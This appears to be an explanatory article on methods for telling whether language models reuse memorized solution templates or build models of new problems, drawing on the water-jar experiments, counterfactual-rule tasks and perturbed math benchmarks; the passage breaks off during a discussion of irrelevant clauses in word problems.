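# How to tell whether a language model recalls a solution template or builds a new model of a problem

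## Recalling a solution and working one out

A large language model writes text by predicting one word or piece of a word at a time. When it solves a problem in mathematics, logic or programming, it may have reused a solution pattern that it learned from similar problems in training, or it may have worked out how the objects, rules and goal of this particular problem fit together. Both methods often give the same answer, so a correct answer is weak evidence of which one the model used. The difference matters most for problems that nobody has solved before, where there may be no pattern to reuse. Psychologists faced the same difficulty in studying people long before language models existed, and their experiments supply much of the vocabulary and one very good test.

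### How a model learns and how people score it

Developers first pretrain a language model on an enormous body of text, much of it from the internet, adjusting the numbers inside the model (its weights) so that it gets better at predicting the next piece of text. The training text includes textbooks, past exam papers, puzzle sites and their answer keys. Most developers then add reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts tasks, a program or a person scores each attempt, and the training procedure makes high-scoring behaviour more likely. In mathematics and programming, the score can come from an automatic check of the final answer.

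Researchers usually use reinforcement learning to make reasoning models, which are language models that write out long working, called a chain of thought, before they answer. Nwadike, Iklassov and colleagues (2026) point out in *Measuring AI Reasoning* that a transformer, the network design behind most current language models, carries out only a fixed depth of computation each time it produces a piece of text. A problem that takes an unpredictable number of steps to solve will not generally fit within that depth. A chain of thought lets the model continue past it by writing down partial results and reading them back.

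People compare models using benchmarks, which are fixed sets of problems with known answers. The score is usually the share of problems the model answers correctly. Interpreting it depends on the training distribution, meaning the kinds of material the model trained on and how common each kind was. Problems are out-of-distribution if they differ from that material in a way that matters for solving them. Contamination is the opposite extreme, where the test problems or close copies of them were in the training data. Researchers have separate methods for detecting it.

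### Four ways to be right

Some cases fall between copying an answer and deriving one, and it helps to have names for them. In *Representation Robustness under Executable Reasoning Constraints in Large Language Models*, Nath, Graf and colleagues (2026) gave five models school algebra problems. In one, roughly paraphrased, George rides a bus out of town at 20 miles an hour and walks back at 3 miles an hour, and the whole trip takes six hours. How far did he go? If x is the distance one way, then x/20 + x/3 = 6, and x is 360/23, or about 15.7 miles.

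A model might produce 360/23 because this exact problem and its answer were in its training data. Reproducing the text or answer of one particular training item is called *instance memorization*. Researchers can test directly for the verbatim kind. In *From Memorization to Reasoning in the Spectrum of Loss Curvature*, Merullo, Vatsavaya and colleagues (2025) gave the model OLMo-2 the first 64 tokens (words or pieces of words) of passages from its public training data and checked whether it produced the next 48 tokens of the original.

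A *solution template* is a learned procedure with slots to fill, which a model applies when a problem has features that resemble earlier problems. In this example, those features are a journey out and back, two speeds and one total time, and the procedure divides the total time by the sum of 1/20 and 1/3. The template still works for a combination of speeds and hours that appears nowhere in the training data, so it is already a form of generalization. Some critics believe that language models consist of little more than such templates.

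*Recombination* joins known methods in an order or setting not seen before. If the question asks for George's bus fare at ten cents a mile after a 20 percent discount, a solver can use the out-and-back procedure and then apply the discount procedure to the result, even if no training problem paired the two.

Suppose the road home is twice as long as the road out. All the cues for the template are still there, but its answer of 15.7 miles is now wrong. A solver needs a *problem model* to get this version right, which is a representation of this problem's objects, rules and goal, built from its statement, from which a solution follows. Here the model has one leg of length x by bus, another of length 2x on foot, and six hours in total. The equation becomes x/20 + 2x/3 = 6, so George got about 8.4 miles out of town.

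These four differ by degree, and a single answer can mix them. The solver who wrote the last equation still recalled that time is distance divided by speed, and probably also how to solve a linear equation. Merullo and colleagues place such cases on a spectrum between verbatim recitation and wholly new reasoning. A fact like the capital of France falls somewhere in the middle, since a model has memorized it but can use it in sentences it never saw. *Memorization and Generalization in Generative Models* (2026) reports newer analytical work showing that one network can store individual facts and learn general rules at the same time. Learning theorists had long treated memorization as the opposite of generalization.

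Whether a model recalls an answer or works it out also depends on what it has seen before. Nwadike and colleagues imagine one model that has seen three grade-school word problems of the same type and another that has seen 10,000. The fourth problem may take real multi-step work, while the 10,001st can be routine completion, even if it is no harder on paper. They base their main distinction on something else, reserving the word "reasoning" for a search in which intermediate results determine both the next step and when to stop. That definition is useful for some purposes, but it does not separate recalling a template from building a model of the problem, since long division also fits it and schoolchildren do long division by rote.

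### Luchins's water jars

In 1942 the psychologist Abraham Luchins published an experiment that uses simple arithmetic to separate recalling a template from building a model of the problem. The solver has three unmarked jars, A, B and C, and must measure out a target amount of water. The first five problems are practice, and all of them can be solved by filling B, then pouring off enough to fill A once and C twice (B − A − 2C). The next two, called "critical" problems, can be solved either by that procedure or by a shorter one, A − C or A + C. The practised procedure fails on the next problem, called the "extinction" problem, which is followed by two more critical problems. *Einstellungs-Effekte* (Luchins and Luchins, 1996), a later report on the same task, lists all ten problems, three of which are enough to show the design.

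| Type of problem | Jars A, B, C | Target | B − A − 2C | A − C |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Practice | 21, 127, 3 | 100 | 100 | 18 |
| Critical | 23, 49, 3 | 20 | 20 | 20 |
| Extinction | 28, 76, 3 | 25 | 42 | 25 |

On the critical problem, a solver who ends up with 20 units may have poured either way, and an observer has to watch the pouring to tell which. On the extinction problem, the practised procedure leaves 42 units in the jar instead of the target of 25.

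Luchins's original subjects included 79 Brooklyn College students who kept using B − A − 2C through the end of practice. They used it for 82% of their answers on the first two critical problems, 56% failed the extinction problem, and they returned to it for 64% of their answers on the last two critical problems. The effect was weaker in the later report, where the corresponding figures for 54 students who had also kept using the template were 56%, 14% and 23%. Luchins and Luchins suggest several reasons, including more mathematics and engineering students in the sample and less drill in schools. They also mention that some students may have read about the jars in a book, which would be a human case of contamination.

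In *Increased Practice with "Set" Problems Hinders Performance on the Water Jar Task*, Crooks and McNeil (2009) excluded 16 people who already knew the task, then randomly assigned 81 undergraduates to 0, 1, 5, 10, 20 or 40 practice problems. With no practice, 76% used the short method on both of the first critical problems; after 40 practice problems, 7% did. Over the same range, success on the extinction problem fell from 95% to 43%. Extinction scores held up well until somewhere past ten practice problems, but each group had only about a dozen people, so the exact shape of the decline is uncertain.

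Every group solved at least 95% of the practice problems, and the students with the most practice were the fastest. They took 18 seconds on their last practice problem, compared with 32 seconds for students who had only one. A benchmark made only of practice problems would have put the most practiced group, which was also the least flexible, at or near the top.

### Finding where the predictions part

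The jar with 42 units in it is a model for how to build a test. Let T be the hypothesis that the solver is running the template, and M the hypothesis that the solver has built a model of the problem. An observed answer multiplies the odds between them by

P(answer | T) / P(answer | M).

On the critical problem, both hypotheses predict 20, so the likelihood ratio is close to 1 and even a thousand such problems would not help an observer decide between them. On the extinction problem, T predicts 42 and M predicts 25, so a single answer can change the odds considerably. Behavioural tests of language models therefore use problems on which recall and construction predict different answers.

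Some wrong answers are therefore stronger evidence of recall than others. An answer of 31 might come from a subtraction error, but 42 is what the template produces and is hard to explain any other way. The right answer, 25, rules out B − A − 2C but not every template, because A − C is itself a short procedure that a solver could have learned elsewhere.

Fascendini, McGregor and colleagues (2026), in *The Riddle Riddle*, applied the principle to nine language models, including GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. They collected 30 well-known riddles and changed a few words in each to remove the trick. In one riddle, a cowboy rides into town on Friday, stays three days and rides out on Friday; the solution is that Friday is his horse's name. In the edited version, he rides out on Monday, and the answer is just that Monday is three days after Friday. A system that responds to the riddle's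 familiar wording will still answer that Friday is the horse.

The models answered 84.9% of the genuine riddles correctly and 50.7% of the edited ones. A hundred human participants showed the reverse, answering 50.5% of the genuine riddles and 80.5% of the edited ones correctly. As with the 42 units of water, the kind of error is informative, since 90.8% of the models' errors on edited riddles came from looking for a trick that was no longer there. The experimenters also checked for memorization by giving each model the first 40% of a genuine riddle and asking for the rest. The better a model could recite a riddle, the more likely it was to solve that riddle and the *less* likely it was to solve the edited version. We would expect this pattern if the models relied on the stored answer in both cases.

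The result is limited because none of the models used an extended reasoning mode, so their figures describe quick answers. Even so, Gemini 3.1 Pro changed its approach appropriately on most of the edited items. The human figures are also less impressive than they seem. People did well on the edited riddles and badly on the real ones, which is roughly what would happen if they took every question literally out of habit.

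### Schemas and small temporary models

A solution template is very like what psychologists call a schema, a stored outline of a type of problem. In Kintsch and Greeno's 1985 theory, reading a word problem activates a schema in long-term memory, and the reader puts the numbers into its slots. Roth, Nuerk and colleagues (2025), in *Can't help processing numbers with text*, contrast this with situation-model theories, in which the reader first represents what is happening in the story and works out the arithmetic from that. Most researchers now agree that people need some representation of the situation, though schemas work well enough for certain types of problem. *The interaction of linguistic and arithmetic factors affects adult performance*, a study of adults, supports the same conclusion. If people only matched keywords to schemas, only changes to the keyword should have mattered, but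 other features of the problems mattered too.

The term "problem model" comes from research on how people solve word problems. In *Comprehension of Arithmetic Word-Problems*, Hegarty et al. (1995) proposed that successful solvers build a model of the situation and use it to plan a solution. They proposed that unsuccessful solvers instead pick out numbers and keywords and calculate with them straight away, a strategy they called direct translation. Their evidence was where solvers looked while reading and whether solvers later remembered a problem's meaning or its exact wording.

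The two strategies predict different answers on some problems. In an example from *Word Problem Solving in Contemporary Math Education* (2016), a bottle of olive oil costs 7 euros at the grocery store, "2 euro more than at the supermarket", and the solver must find the price of seven bottles at the supermarket. A solver using direct translation adds because of the word "more" and gets 9 × 7 = 63. A solver with a model of the two shops subtracts and gets 5 × 7 = 35. If the problem instead says that the oil costs 2 euros more at the supermarket, both strategies give 63. Roth and colleagues repeat an old question that shows an extreme case of direct translation. It gives the number of animals on a ship, 26 sheep and 10 goats, and asks how old the captain is. Most people in the study they cite added or subtracted.

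Experts use schemas too. *Categorization and Representation of Physics Problems by Experts and Novices* (Chi, Feltovich and Glaser, 1981) started a line of research on how people sort physics problems. The classic finding of that research is that novices group problems by what they depict, such as inclines or pendulums, while experts group them by the principle that solves them, such as conservation of energy. On this account, both groups have categories, but the experts' categories are based on better cues. However, Wolf, Dougherty and Kortemeyer note in *Differentiating expert and novice cognitive structures* that replications frequently fail, because whether the sorting separates experts from novices depends heavily on which problems the experimenter chose. The results of a test for language models may depend on the choice of problems in the same way.

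When no schema fits a problem, people apparently build a small model of it, piece by piece. In *"Just in Time" World Modeling Supports Human Planning and Reasoning*, Chen, Cheyette and colleagues (2026) asked people to predict where a ball would land after falling through a field of obstacles, then tested their memory for individual obstacles. They propose that the mind begins with little more than the ball and the floor. It simulates a short stretch of the fall, looks just ahead for anything the ball might hit, adds that object to its model, and simulates the next stretch. It drops objects that have not been useful for a while.

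A rival theory holds that people represent the objects that make a difference to the outcome. On ordinary scenes, the two theories' predictions about memory had a correlation of 0.93, so those scenes could hardly decide between them. The experimenters therefore followed Luchins's approach and built scenes where the theories disagree. Some obstacles lay in the ball's path but did not change which of five bins it would land in. Others would change the bin a good deal if the ball hit them, but it would reach them only about half the time. The rival theory implies that people will forget the first kind of obstacle, but participants remembered those obstacles well. The just-in-time account's predictions correlated with human memory at 0.84, and the rival theory's at −0.65.

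These tasks were simple, with static pictures that stayed in view and a single ball to follow. Chen and colleagues expect people in familiar surroundings to combine this step-by-step building with stored knowledge, as when they plan a walk through their home town from landmarks they already know. Still, the findings give a sensible standard for machines. People evidently manage with a partial model that lasts as long as the task does, so a machine's model need not be a complete replica of the problem.

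### Two opposite errors

People can easily mistake recall for understanding. Quanta Magazine's *Are We Thinking Correctly About AI Intelligence?* (2026), an interview with the computer scientist Melanie Mitchell, brings up the warning of Clever Hans, a horse that appeared to do arithmetic in the early 1900s. Hans tapped out correct answers with a hoof, but he was reacting to small involuntary movements by the people asking the questions. This became clear only when someone tested him with questioners who did not know the answers, and he failed. High scores on problems that resemble a language model's training data carry the same risk of being misread.

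The opposite error is to take any failure as proof that the solver can only recall. Crooks and McNeil randomly assigned some students 40 practice problems and others none, and 95% of those who got none solved the extinction problem. So most of the students who failed it after heavy practice could presumably have solved it before practicing. Their failure is good evidence of which procedure they used that time, but not of what they were able to do.

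Public argument about language models has swung between these errors. Quanta Magazine's *Is AI Reasoning Right for the Wrong Reasons?* (2026) recounts how Apple researchers described an "illusion of thinking" in reasoning models, whose accuracy collapsed on some surprisingly simple tasks. It also reports that models of the same general kind later reached gold-medal scores at the International Mathematical Olympiad and, in May 2026, solved a well-known open research problem. These results are compatible, because a solver can build a model of one problem and fall back on a template for another, as the students with the jars did within a single session.

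Some failures come from the required answer format rather than from recalling a solution or working one out. In one condition, Nath and colleagues told models to output only a final answer and marked any response that included an explanation as wrong. In another, the models wrote a short program, which the experimenters then ran. Several models that had done poorly with bare answers could do the algebra when they wrote programs. But accuracy still often shifted when the same problem appeared as a story, an equation or an equation spelled out in words, so the answer format explains only some of the failures.

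## Changing the rules of a familiar task

Luchins made a practised procedure fail by changing the sizes of the jars. Keeping the numbers the same but changing a rule that solvers normally take for granted, such as the number base, can have the same effect. *Reasoning or Reciting?* (Wu, Qiu and colleagues, 2023; conference version 2024) presents eleven tests for language models based on this idea. Later researchers have reused the design and argued about what a drop in score means.

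### The same sum in base 9

Wu and colleagues write a task as a function f_w(x), where f is the task itself, such as addition, and x is the input, such as 27 + 62. The subscript w is the set of assumptions the solver works under, such as the number base. An ordinary benchmark tests whether a model can handle a new x, while their test keeps f and x the same and changes w. The version with the usual assumptions is the *default task*, and the version with one of them replaced is a *counterfactual variant*.

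In base 10, 27 + 62 is 89. Base 9 has only the digits 0 to 8, so a solver carries whenever a column reaches nine. In the right-hand column, 7 + 2 makes nine, so the solver writes 0 and carries 1. In the left-hand column, 2 + 6 + 1 also makes nine, so the solver again writes 0 and carries 1. The answer is 100. The base-9 numbers 27, 62 and 100 are 25, 56 and 81 in base 10, and 25 + 56 is 81.

A solver that applies the base-10 template will answer 89, which cannot be right because base 9 has no digit 9. A solver that does the sum in base 10 and then converts the result will answer 108. So a wrong answer can indicate which method the solver used, as it did with the jars.

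A second example is ThonPy, a programming language that Wu and colleagues invented. It is identical to Python except that it counts positions from 1 instead of 0, so item 4 of the string "qrstu" is t rather than u. MATLAB and R also count from 1, so the rule is unusual only for a language that looks like Python. Subtracting 1 from every number in square brackets will not always work, because Python also uses square brackets to look up dictionary entries by label.

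A model that has learned an addition procedure with the base as a setting should do about as well in base 9 as in base 10, but its score should fall in base 9 if the procedure it learned works only in base 10.

### Checking that the model understood the instruction

A model might also fail in base 9 because it did not understand the instruction. Wu and colleagues therefore added a comprehension check, a much easier question that states the new rule in the same words but has a different answer under the old rule. For arithmetic, they asked which number comes next. For example, the number after 78 is 79 in base 10 but 80 in base 9. For ThonPy, they used a simple program, such as one that prints item 4 of "qrstu".

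GPT-4 passed 90.0% of the checks in base 9. When told to think step by step, it got 38.6% of the two-digit additions right in base 9, compared with 98.2% in base 10. So in most cases it could apply the rule to an easy question but failed to apply it in a sum. The check is less helpful for weaker models. GPT-3.5 passed only 56.0% of the checks in base 11, so some of its failures at base-11 addition may come from not understanding the instruction.

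Passing the check shows that the instruction had some effect, but a model could still have only a weak grasp of base 9. It may be able to carry once when it counts from 78 to 80 but lose track when a sum needs two carries.

### What the models of 2023 did

Wu and colleagues tested GPT-4, GPT-3.5, an early version of Claude and Google's PaLM-2. The table gives GPT-4's scores with a prompt to think step by step. For writing programs, it gives the success rate of single attempts without that prompt. A range means the experimenters tried several changes of the same kind.

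| Task | Changed assumption | Default task (%) | Counterfactual variant (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adding two-digit numbers | Base 9 | 98.2 | 38.6 |
| Predicting what a program prints | Lists start at 1 | 73.5 | 24.8 |
| Writing a program | Lists start at 1 | 82.5 | 40.5 |
| Finding a sentence's subject and verb | Different word order | 76.0 | 66.0–70.0 |
| Judging whether a conclusion follows | Premises contradict common sense | 98.8 | 82.7 |
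| Giving the coordinates of objects | Compass directions swapped or rotated | 98.0 | 9.0–71.0 |
| Drawing an object with code | Object upside down or turned | 86.0 | 47.0–52.0 |
| Fingering guitar chords | Strings retuned | 42.5 | 10.0–25.8 |
| Naming a note in a famous tune | Different key | 64.3 | 44.9 |
| Judging whether a chess opening is legal | Knights and bishops swapped | 87.8 | 53.6 |
| Completing a set in the card game SET | Rule for one attribute inverted | 100.0 | 61.0 |

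These figures are old, but their pattern is still useful. GPT-4 did better in bases 8 and 16 (60.2% and 74.0%) than in bases 9 and 11 (38.6% and 56.5%), although 9 and 11 are closer to 10. Wu and colleagues think this is because bases 8 and 16 are more common in text. GPT-4 also did best with drop-D among the altered guitar tunings, and drop-D is popular among guitarists. The accuracy of a general procedure should not depend so much on how often people have written about a setting.

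Longer sums had a similar effect. When the numbers grew from two digits to four, GPT-4's accuracy fell from 98.2% to 83.4% in base 10 and from 56.5% to 8.9% in base 11.

Most of the scores on counterfactual variants were still well above what guessing would give, though not in chess, where guessing would score 50%. The kinds of problem that were easier for GPT-4 under the usual rules also tended to be easier under the changed ones. When the prompt included 16 worked examples, accuracy in base 9 rose from 38.6% to 88.4% with no change to the model's weights. Wu and colleagues conclude that reasoning and reciting coexist on a continuum, which seems right. The worked examples may have helped GPT-4 use an understanding of base 9 that it already had, or they may have given it a new template to copy.

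### Is the new rule just harder?

People are slow in base 9 too. Most would have to think about 7 + 2 and might forget to carry, even if they understood the system. Wu and colleagues suggest that people could adapt given enough time, but they did not test anyone. They also acknowledge that some of their variants may be harder for reasons unrelated to memory. Sums in base 9 have slightly more digits on average. A musician who needs a note from a tune in an unusual key may recall it in the familiar key and then shift it, which takes two steps instead of one.

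GPT-4 probably did worse at addition in base 9 because it had so little practice with it that each step was much less reliable. Extra length is not enough to explain the result. If a sum in base 9 took as much work as two sums in base 10, each with GPT-4's usual reliability, its accuracy would be 0.982 × 0.982, or about 96%. To lower accuracy to 38.6%, a sum in base 9 would have to take as much work as about 52 sums in base 10.

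That explanation leaves the main question open, because a solver that falls back on base 10 and one that understands base 9 but makes slips will both lose points. To tell them apart, researchers have since tested whether people lose points on the same change and counted how many wrong answers are the ones the old rule would give.

### The dispute over letter strings

The comparison with people came out of a debate about analogies. If abcd changes to abce, what should ijkl change to? Most people answer ijkm, because the last letter moved forward one place in the alphabet. In 2023 the psychologists Taylor Webb, Keith Holyoak and Hongjing Lu reported that GPT-3 matched or beat college students on many problems like this without any training on them. They concluded that an ability to reason by analogy had emerged in the model.

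The ordinary alphabet is extremely common in training text, so critics changed it. In *Response*, Hodel and West (2023) gave GPT-3 a shuffled alphabet and wider gaps between letters. In *Evaluating the Robustness of Analogical Reasoning in Large Language Models*, Lewis and Mitchell (2024) moved 2, 5, 10 or 20 letters, or replaced the alphabet with a list of symbols, and printed the new order in every prompt. In an alphabet that begins a, u, c, d, e, for example, the letter after a is u.

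On the simplest problems, people did about as well with the strange alphabets as with the ordinary one, while the GPT models got worse, especially with symbols. Averaged over all the alphabets, people got 75.4% right, GPT-3 48.8% and GPT-4 45.2%. GPT-4 named the next letter correctly every time in a comprehension check that Lewis and Mitchell borrowed from Wu and colleagues. The human advantage was much smaller on harder problems. With one added complication, such as a reversed string, people got 35.8% right and GPT-3 33.3%.

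Webb, Holyoak and Lu (2024), in *Evidence from counterfactual tasks supports emergent analogical reasoning in large language models*, replied that the critics had mostly measured counting. Suppose the 6th to 10th letters of a shuffled alphabet are b, f, z, t and n, and the 21st to 25th are p, d, i, c and s. If bfzt changes to bfzn, what should pdic change to? They argued that a solver has to convert the letters into positions. The first string goes from 6, 7, 8, 9 to 6, 7, 8, 10, so the second goes from 21, 22, 23, 24 to 21, 22, 23, 25, which is pdis. Language models at the time were bad at counting along a list. When Webb and colleagues let GPT-4 write and run programs, it began using them to look up positions without being told to, and it did about as well as people on a sample of 120 problems. Without the programs, it did significantly worse than people.

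Lewis and Mitchell answered that a solver only has to see that n comes after t and s comes after c, and doesn't need to know that c is the 24th letter.

The comprehension check partly supports Lewis and Mitchell, because GPT-4 could find the next letter when asked only for that. But finding one letter is easier than finding several while also working out what changed. The programs show that GPT-4 could often identify the rule in an alphabet it had rarely or never used, which is hard to explain if it only had a template for the ordinary alphabet. However, a program that converts letters to positions also turns a strange problem into a very familiar one, a number sequence. Lewis and Mitchell point out that the programs helped less with sorting a string or repairing a broken one, where number patterns are less useful. GPT-4 therefore seems to be recombining familiar methods.

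Another of Lewis and Mitchell's experiments, in which the solver fills in the missing entry in a grid of digits, is harder to explain by counting. GPT-4 got 81.0% right when the gap was in its usual place at the bottom right, and 47.7% when it could be anywhere. People scored 71.5% and 77.1%. GPT-4 correctly identified the gap's position in all nine places on a simple grid, so its lower score was not due to an inability to locate the gap. Replacing the digits with symbols hardly affected its score, even though this made the grids look much stranger.

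### Counting returns to the old rule

*MATHEMAGIC* (O'Brien, Haddow and colleagues, 2025) examines models' wrong answers. It applies nine altered rules to short calculations from school word problems. Under one rule, plus signs might mean multiplication. Under others, the solver reverses the digits of every number, adds a constant to the result or writes the result in another base. A program generates new questions for each test, so a model cannot have memorized the answer key. Sometimes the prompt states the rule, and sometimes the model has to infer it from up to 512 worked examples.

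O'Brien and colleagues recorded how often each model gave the answer that would be right in ordinary arithmetic. That answer is sometimes also right under the new rule. For example, 2 + 2 is still 4 if plus and times trade places. About 20% of the questions were like this, and most models scored about 20% when they had neither the rule nor any examples. An ordinary answer therefore counts as a return to the old rule only if it is wrong under the new one.

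With the rule stated and no examples, GPT-5 scored 83.7% and the smaller GPT-4o-mini 71.4%. With 512 examples and no stated rule, GPT-5 scored 87.7% and GPT-4o-mini only 47.3%. So GPT-4o-mini could often use a new rule that it could not find from examples. But when the base was changed, the open model Qwen2.5 72B was right only 43.6% of the time, even with the base stated and 512 examples, which fits what Wu and colleagues found.

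As the number of examples grew, Qwen2.5 72B used ordinary arithmetic less often but gave more answers that were wrong under both rules. It had started to apply the new rule, but incorrectly. On some of the harder rules, such as reversing digits, it still often gave the ordinary answer after 512 examples.

The study's most useful part is a control that separates a new rule from a rule that contradicts an old habit. In one version, the usual arithmetic signs swapped meanings. In the other, capital letters replaced them, as in 5 A 4. In both, the model had to work out from examples which operation each symbol stood for. With eight examples, Qwen2.5 72B got 96.4% right with the letters and about 29% with the swapped signs. The operations were no harder, so the signs' old meanings must have interfered. Disguised planning puzzles, which replace familiar words with meaningless ones, are like the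 letter version in that they remove familiar meanings without adding misleading ones. O'Brien and colleagues reported this control only for Qwen2.5 models, so it is unclear whether GPT-5 would have shown the same interference.

### After reinforcement learning

Reinforcement learning on mathematics problems might make a model more flexible, or only better at the usual procedures. Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking RL Evaluation*, used it to train two small Qwen2.5 models on MATH, a benchmark of competition problems. They then had Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro rewrite some of the test problems so that each stated a false rule in place of a real one. A hard perturbation, by contrast, changes a detail of a problem but keeps the rules of mathematics. The model with 7 billion weights fell from 74.8% on the ordinary problems to 41.2% on the rewritten ones, and the model with 3 billion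 fell from 64.2% to 36.0%.

One rewritten problem put addition and subtraction before multiplication and division, so 2 + 3 × 4 would equal 20 instead of 14. The model still calculated in the usual order. Chen, Zhang and colleagues call this definitive evidence that the model recites knowledge instead of reasoning.

That claim is much too strong. An answer counted as correct only if the model applied the false rule, and the larger model did so 41.2% of the time, which would be impossible if it were only reciting. One transcript also cannot show how many of the other failures happened because the model went back to the old rule. Faulty problems probably explain little of the drop, since three doctoral students checked 50 problems and judged about 95% solvable. But the rewritten problems may have been harder, and the experimenters do not report how the models did on them before reinforcement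 learning. The results therefore show that these models were unreliable with false rules, but not whether the training made them more rigid.

### Interventions and strict counterfactuals

The name "counterfactual" is somewhat loose for these tests. The computer scientist Judea Pearl divides causal questions into three levels: what tends to occur together, what would happen if someone changed something, and what would have happened in a particular case if something had been different. Changing the base belongs to the middle level, intervention, which Pearl's notation writes as do(base = 9). The solver only has to redo the sum in the new base. *Executable Counterfactuals* (Vashishtha, Dai and colleagues, 2025) argues that a strict counterfactual also requires the solver to use what actually happened to infer something hidden.

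In one of their problems, Ravi orders catering trays at $68 each, with a 14% discount on that price and an unknown service fee per tray. Six trays cost $353.88, and the solver must find what eleven would have cost. The first step is to work out the fee. Six trays come to $408, or $350.88 after the discount, which leaves $3.00 in fees, or 50 cents a tray. Eleven trays would then have cost $643.28 plus $5.50 in fees, or $648.78. If the fee is given, the solver can skip the first step, and the question becomes an intervention.

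GPT-4o solved 93.1% of such problems when the hidden amount was stated and 68.6% when it wasn't. In a similar test with short computer programs, the reasoning model o4-mini was nearly perfect when given all the inputs, but when three were hidden, it found the complete set of possible answers only 42.3% of the time. Some of this gap must come from the extra work of inferring the hidden values, so it is hard to interpret for the same reason as the gap in base 9.

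Wu and colleagues had already described their method as an informal version of Pearl's do-operation, so the disagreement is mostly about terminology. An intervention is the right tool for finding out whether a model is running an old procedure, but it does not test whether the model can infer a fact that the problem leaves unstated, which is often part of building a problem model. Vashishtha and colleagues also found that reinforcement learning on programs with simple if-else choices improved small models on programs with loops and on word problems like Ravi's, so this kind of training does not have to make a model rigid.

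### Reasoning models in 2026

The gap on letter strings has nearly closed for the best models. In *Alphabet-Sequence Analogical Reasoning Across Large Language Models*, Long, Xu and Parhi (2026) gave each of five models 1,200 problems in a scrambled alphabet, half with neighbouring letters and half with letters two places apart.

| Model | Neighbouring letters (%) | Two places apart (%) |
|---|---|---|
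| GPT-5.4, high effort | 99.17 | 97.33 |
| Kimi-K3 | 90.50 | 85.33 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 80.67 | 76.00 |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 64.33 | 62.67 |
| GLM-5.3 | 58.67 | 29.50 |

People in the earlier study by Webb and colleagues averaged 51.5% on the wider spacing. Long and colleagues did not run the same problems in the ordinary alphabet, so they could not directly measure any gap in scores. The missing comparison hardly matters for GPT-5.4, whose score of 99.17% leaves room for a gap of less than one percentage point, but it matters a lot for GLM-5.3, which might also do badly with the ordinary alphabet. Some errors look like trouble with a particular operation rather than a habit of using the ordinary alphabet, which would presumably hurt on most kinds of problem. At the wider spacing, Qwen3.8-27B got 62.67% right overall but repaired only 3% of the broken sequences.

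How much a model reasons before answering also affects its accuracy. GPT-5.4 got 89.33% of the neighbouring-letter problems right at its lowest effort setting, about ten points less than at its highest. Fascendini and colleagues also tested GPT-5.4 and other models without extended reasoning, and these models often answered edited riddles as if they were the originals. The same model may therefore follow a familiar pattern when it answers quickly and the stated rule when it reasons for longer.

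One reason for caution is that Long and colleagues used a single scrambled alphabet from a benchmark that was already public. That alphabet may have been in the training data, and testing the models on a few newly shuffled alphabets would be an easy way to check.

Models still struggle with changed premises when the consequences are long and open-ended. *The Illusion of What If* (2026) tested six models, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7, on questions that ask what would follow if a fact about the world were different. All six were far from perfect, though they did better on scientific and technical scenarios. The test had no version with the usual facts for comparison, so the scores cannot show whether the models were falling back on what they remembered or losing track of a long chain of consequences.

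## Altered versions of well-known problems

Wu and colleagues kept a task but changed one of its rules. Other researchers keep the rules and edit the problem. What they learn from the answer depends on whether the original solution method still works. *MATH-Perturb* (Huang, Guo and colleagues, 2025) names the two cases. A *simple perturbation* changes a problem but leaves the original method valid, while a *hard perturbation* is a small change that makes the original method fail.

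In the problem about George's bus trip, the out-and-back procedure still works if the bus goes 25 miles an hour instead of 20, so a sound solver should keep using it. But the procedure gives a wrong answer if the road home is twice as long as the road out, and the solver then has to use a different method.

| What the solver relies on | After a simple perturbation | After a hard perturbation |
|---|---|---|
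| Memory of one answer | Wrong, repeats the old answer | Wrong, repeats the old answer |
| Solution template | Right | Wrong, repeats the old method |
| Problem model | Right | Right |

Only a hard perturbation can distinguish a solver that uses a template from one that builds a problem model, because both should pass a simple perturbation. Failing a simple perturbation suggests that the solver memorized the specific problem, or that its template is too narrow to handle a changed name or an extra sentence.

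### New names and numbers

The best-known simple perturbations come from *GSM-Symbolic*, by Mirzadeh, Alizadeh and colleagues (2024). They took 100 problems from GSM8K, a benchmark of grade-school word problems, and replaced the names and numbers in each problem and its worked solution with blanks. A program could then fill in the blanks and calculate the new answer. In a made-up example, a baker makes x trays of y rolls and sells z rolls, leaving xy − z. With 6 trays of 12 rolls and 50 rolls sold, 22 are left. Researchers can generate as many versions as they want, so they get a distribution of scores instead of a single score.

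A model's scores on different versions of a problem set will vary by chance even if it is equally reliable on all of them. If it solves each problem with probability 0.9, its scores on sets of 100 problems have a standard deviation of √(0.9 × 0.1 / 100), or 3 percentage points, so it could score 87% on one set and 93% on the next by chance alone. Changing the numbers in a problem can also make the arithmetic harder, so a drop of a few points is poor evidence of memorization.

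Huang and colleagues' results include a much clearer case. They used 279 of the hardest problems in MATH, a benchmark of competition problems, drawn from both its training set and its test set. MetaMath-13B, a small model specialized in mathematics, solved 32.3% of the training problems but only 5.2% of the test problems. After a simple perturbation, it solved 7.3% of the training problems and 7.8% of the test problems. Its advantage on the training problems had disappeared, as instance memorization predicts.

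Stronger models hardly changed. OpenAI's o1-mini, an early reasoning model, went from 94.3% to 95.0%, and o1-preview scored 87.8% both times. GPT-4o fell from 67.0% to 62.0%, but with only 279 problems, the gap between two such scores can easily move by four points by chance. An earlier group that changed the numbers in MATH problems had reported relative drops of 58% to 80% among older models. Huang and colleagues are probably right to regard the contrast as a sign of progress.

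### Sentences that make no difference

Mirzadeh and colleagues also added clauses that sound relevant but don't affect the answer. In the bakery problem, such a clause might mention that five of the rolls are slightly smaller than the rest. There are still 22 left, but a solver may subtract 5 and get 17. That answer looks like the result of direct translation, the strategy of calculating with whatever numbers are in the text. Adding one such clause lowered accuracy by as much as 65%.

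However, the added clause also makes the problem longer and adds another number. *A Four-Stage Decomposition of Word-Problem Solving and Mechanistic Fragility* (2026) separates these effects. It compares distracting clauses that Claude Opus 4.7 proposed for the GSM-Symbolic problems with neutral filler that the experimenters wrote, some with digits and some without. The distracting clauses lowered accuracy by about ten percentage points with or without a chain of thought. Filler with digits lowered it by 5.2 points with a chain of thought and 6.7 points without one, while filler without digits made no measurable difference. Length therefore does not explain the drop. Between half and two-thirds of it came from the presence of another number, and the rest from the clause's apparent relevance.

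Sun, Dai and colleagues (2025), in *Numerical Sensitivity and Robustness*, found a similar pattern when they added irrelevant sentences to problems. One GSM8K problem asks for Josh's profit after he buys a house for $80,000, spends $50,000 on repairs and raises its value by 150%. The experimenters inserted a remark that Josh either runs for exercise or runs 60 meters each sprint. The last column of the table is for problems with twice as many irrelevant sentences as original ones.

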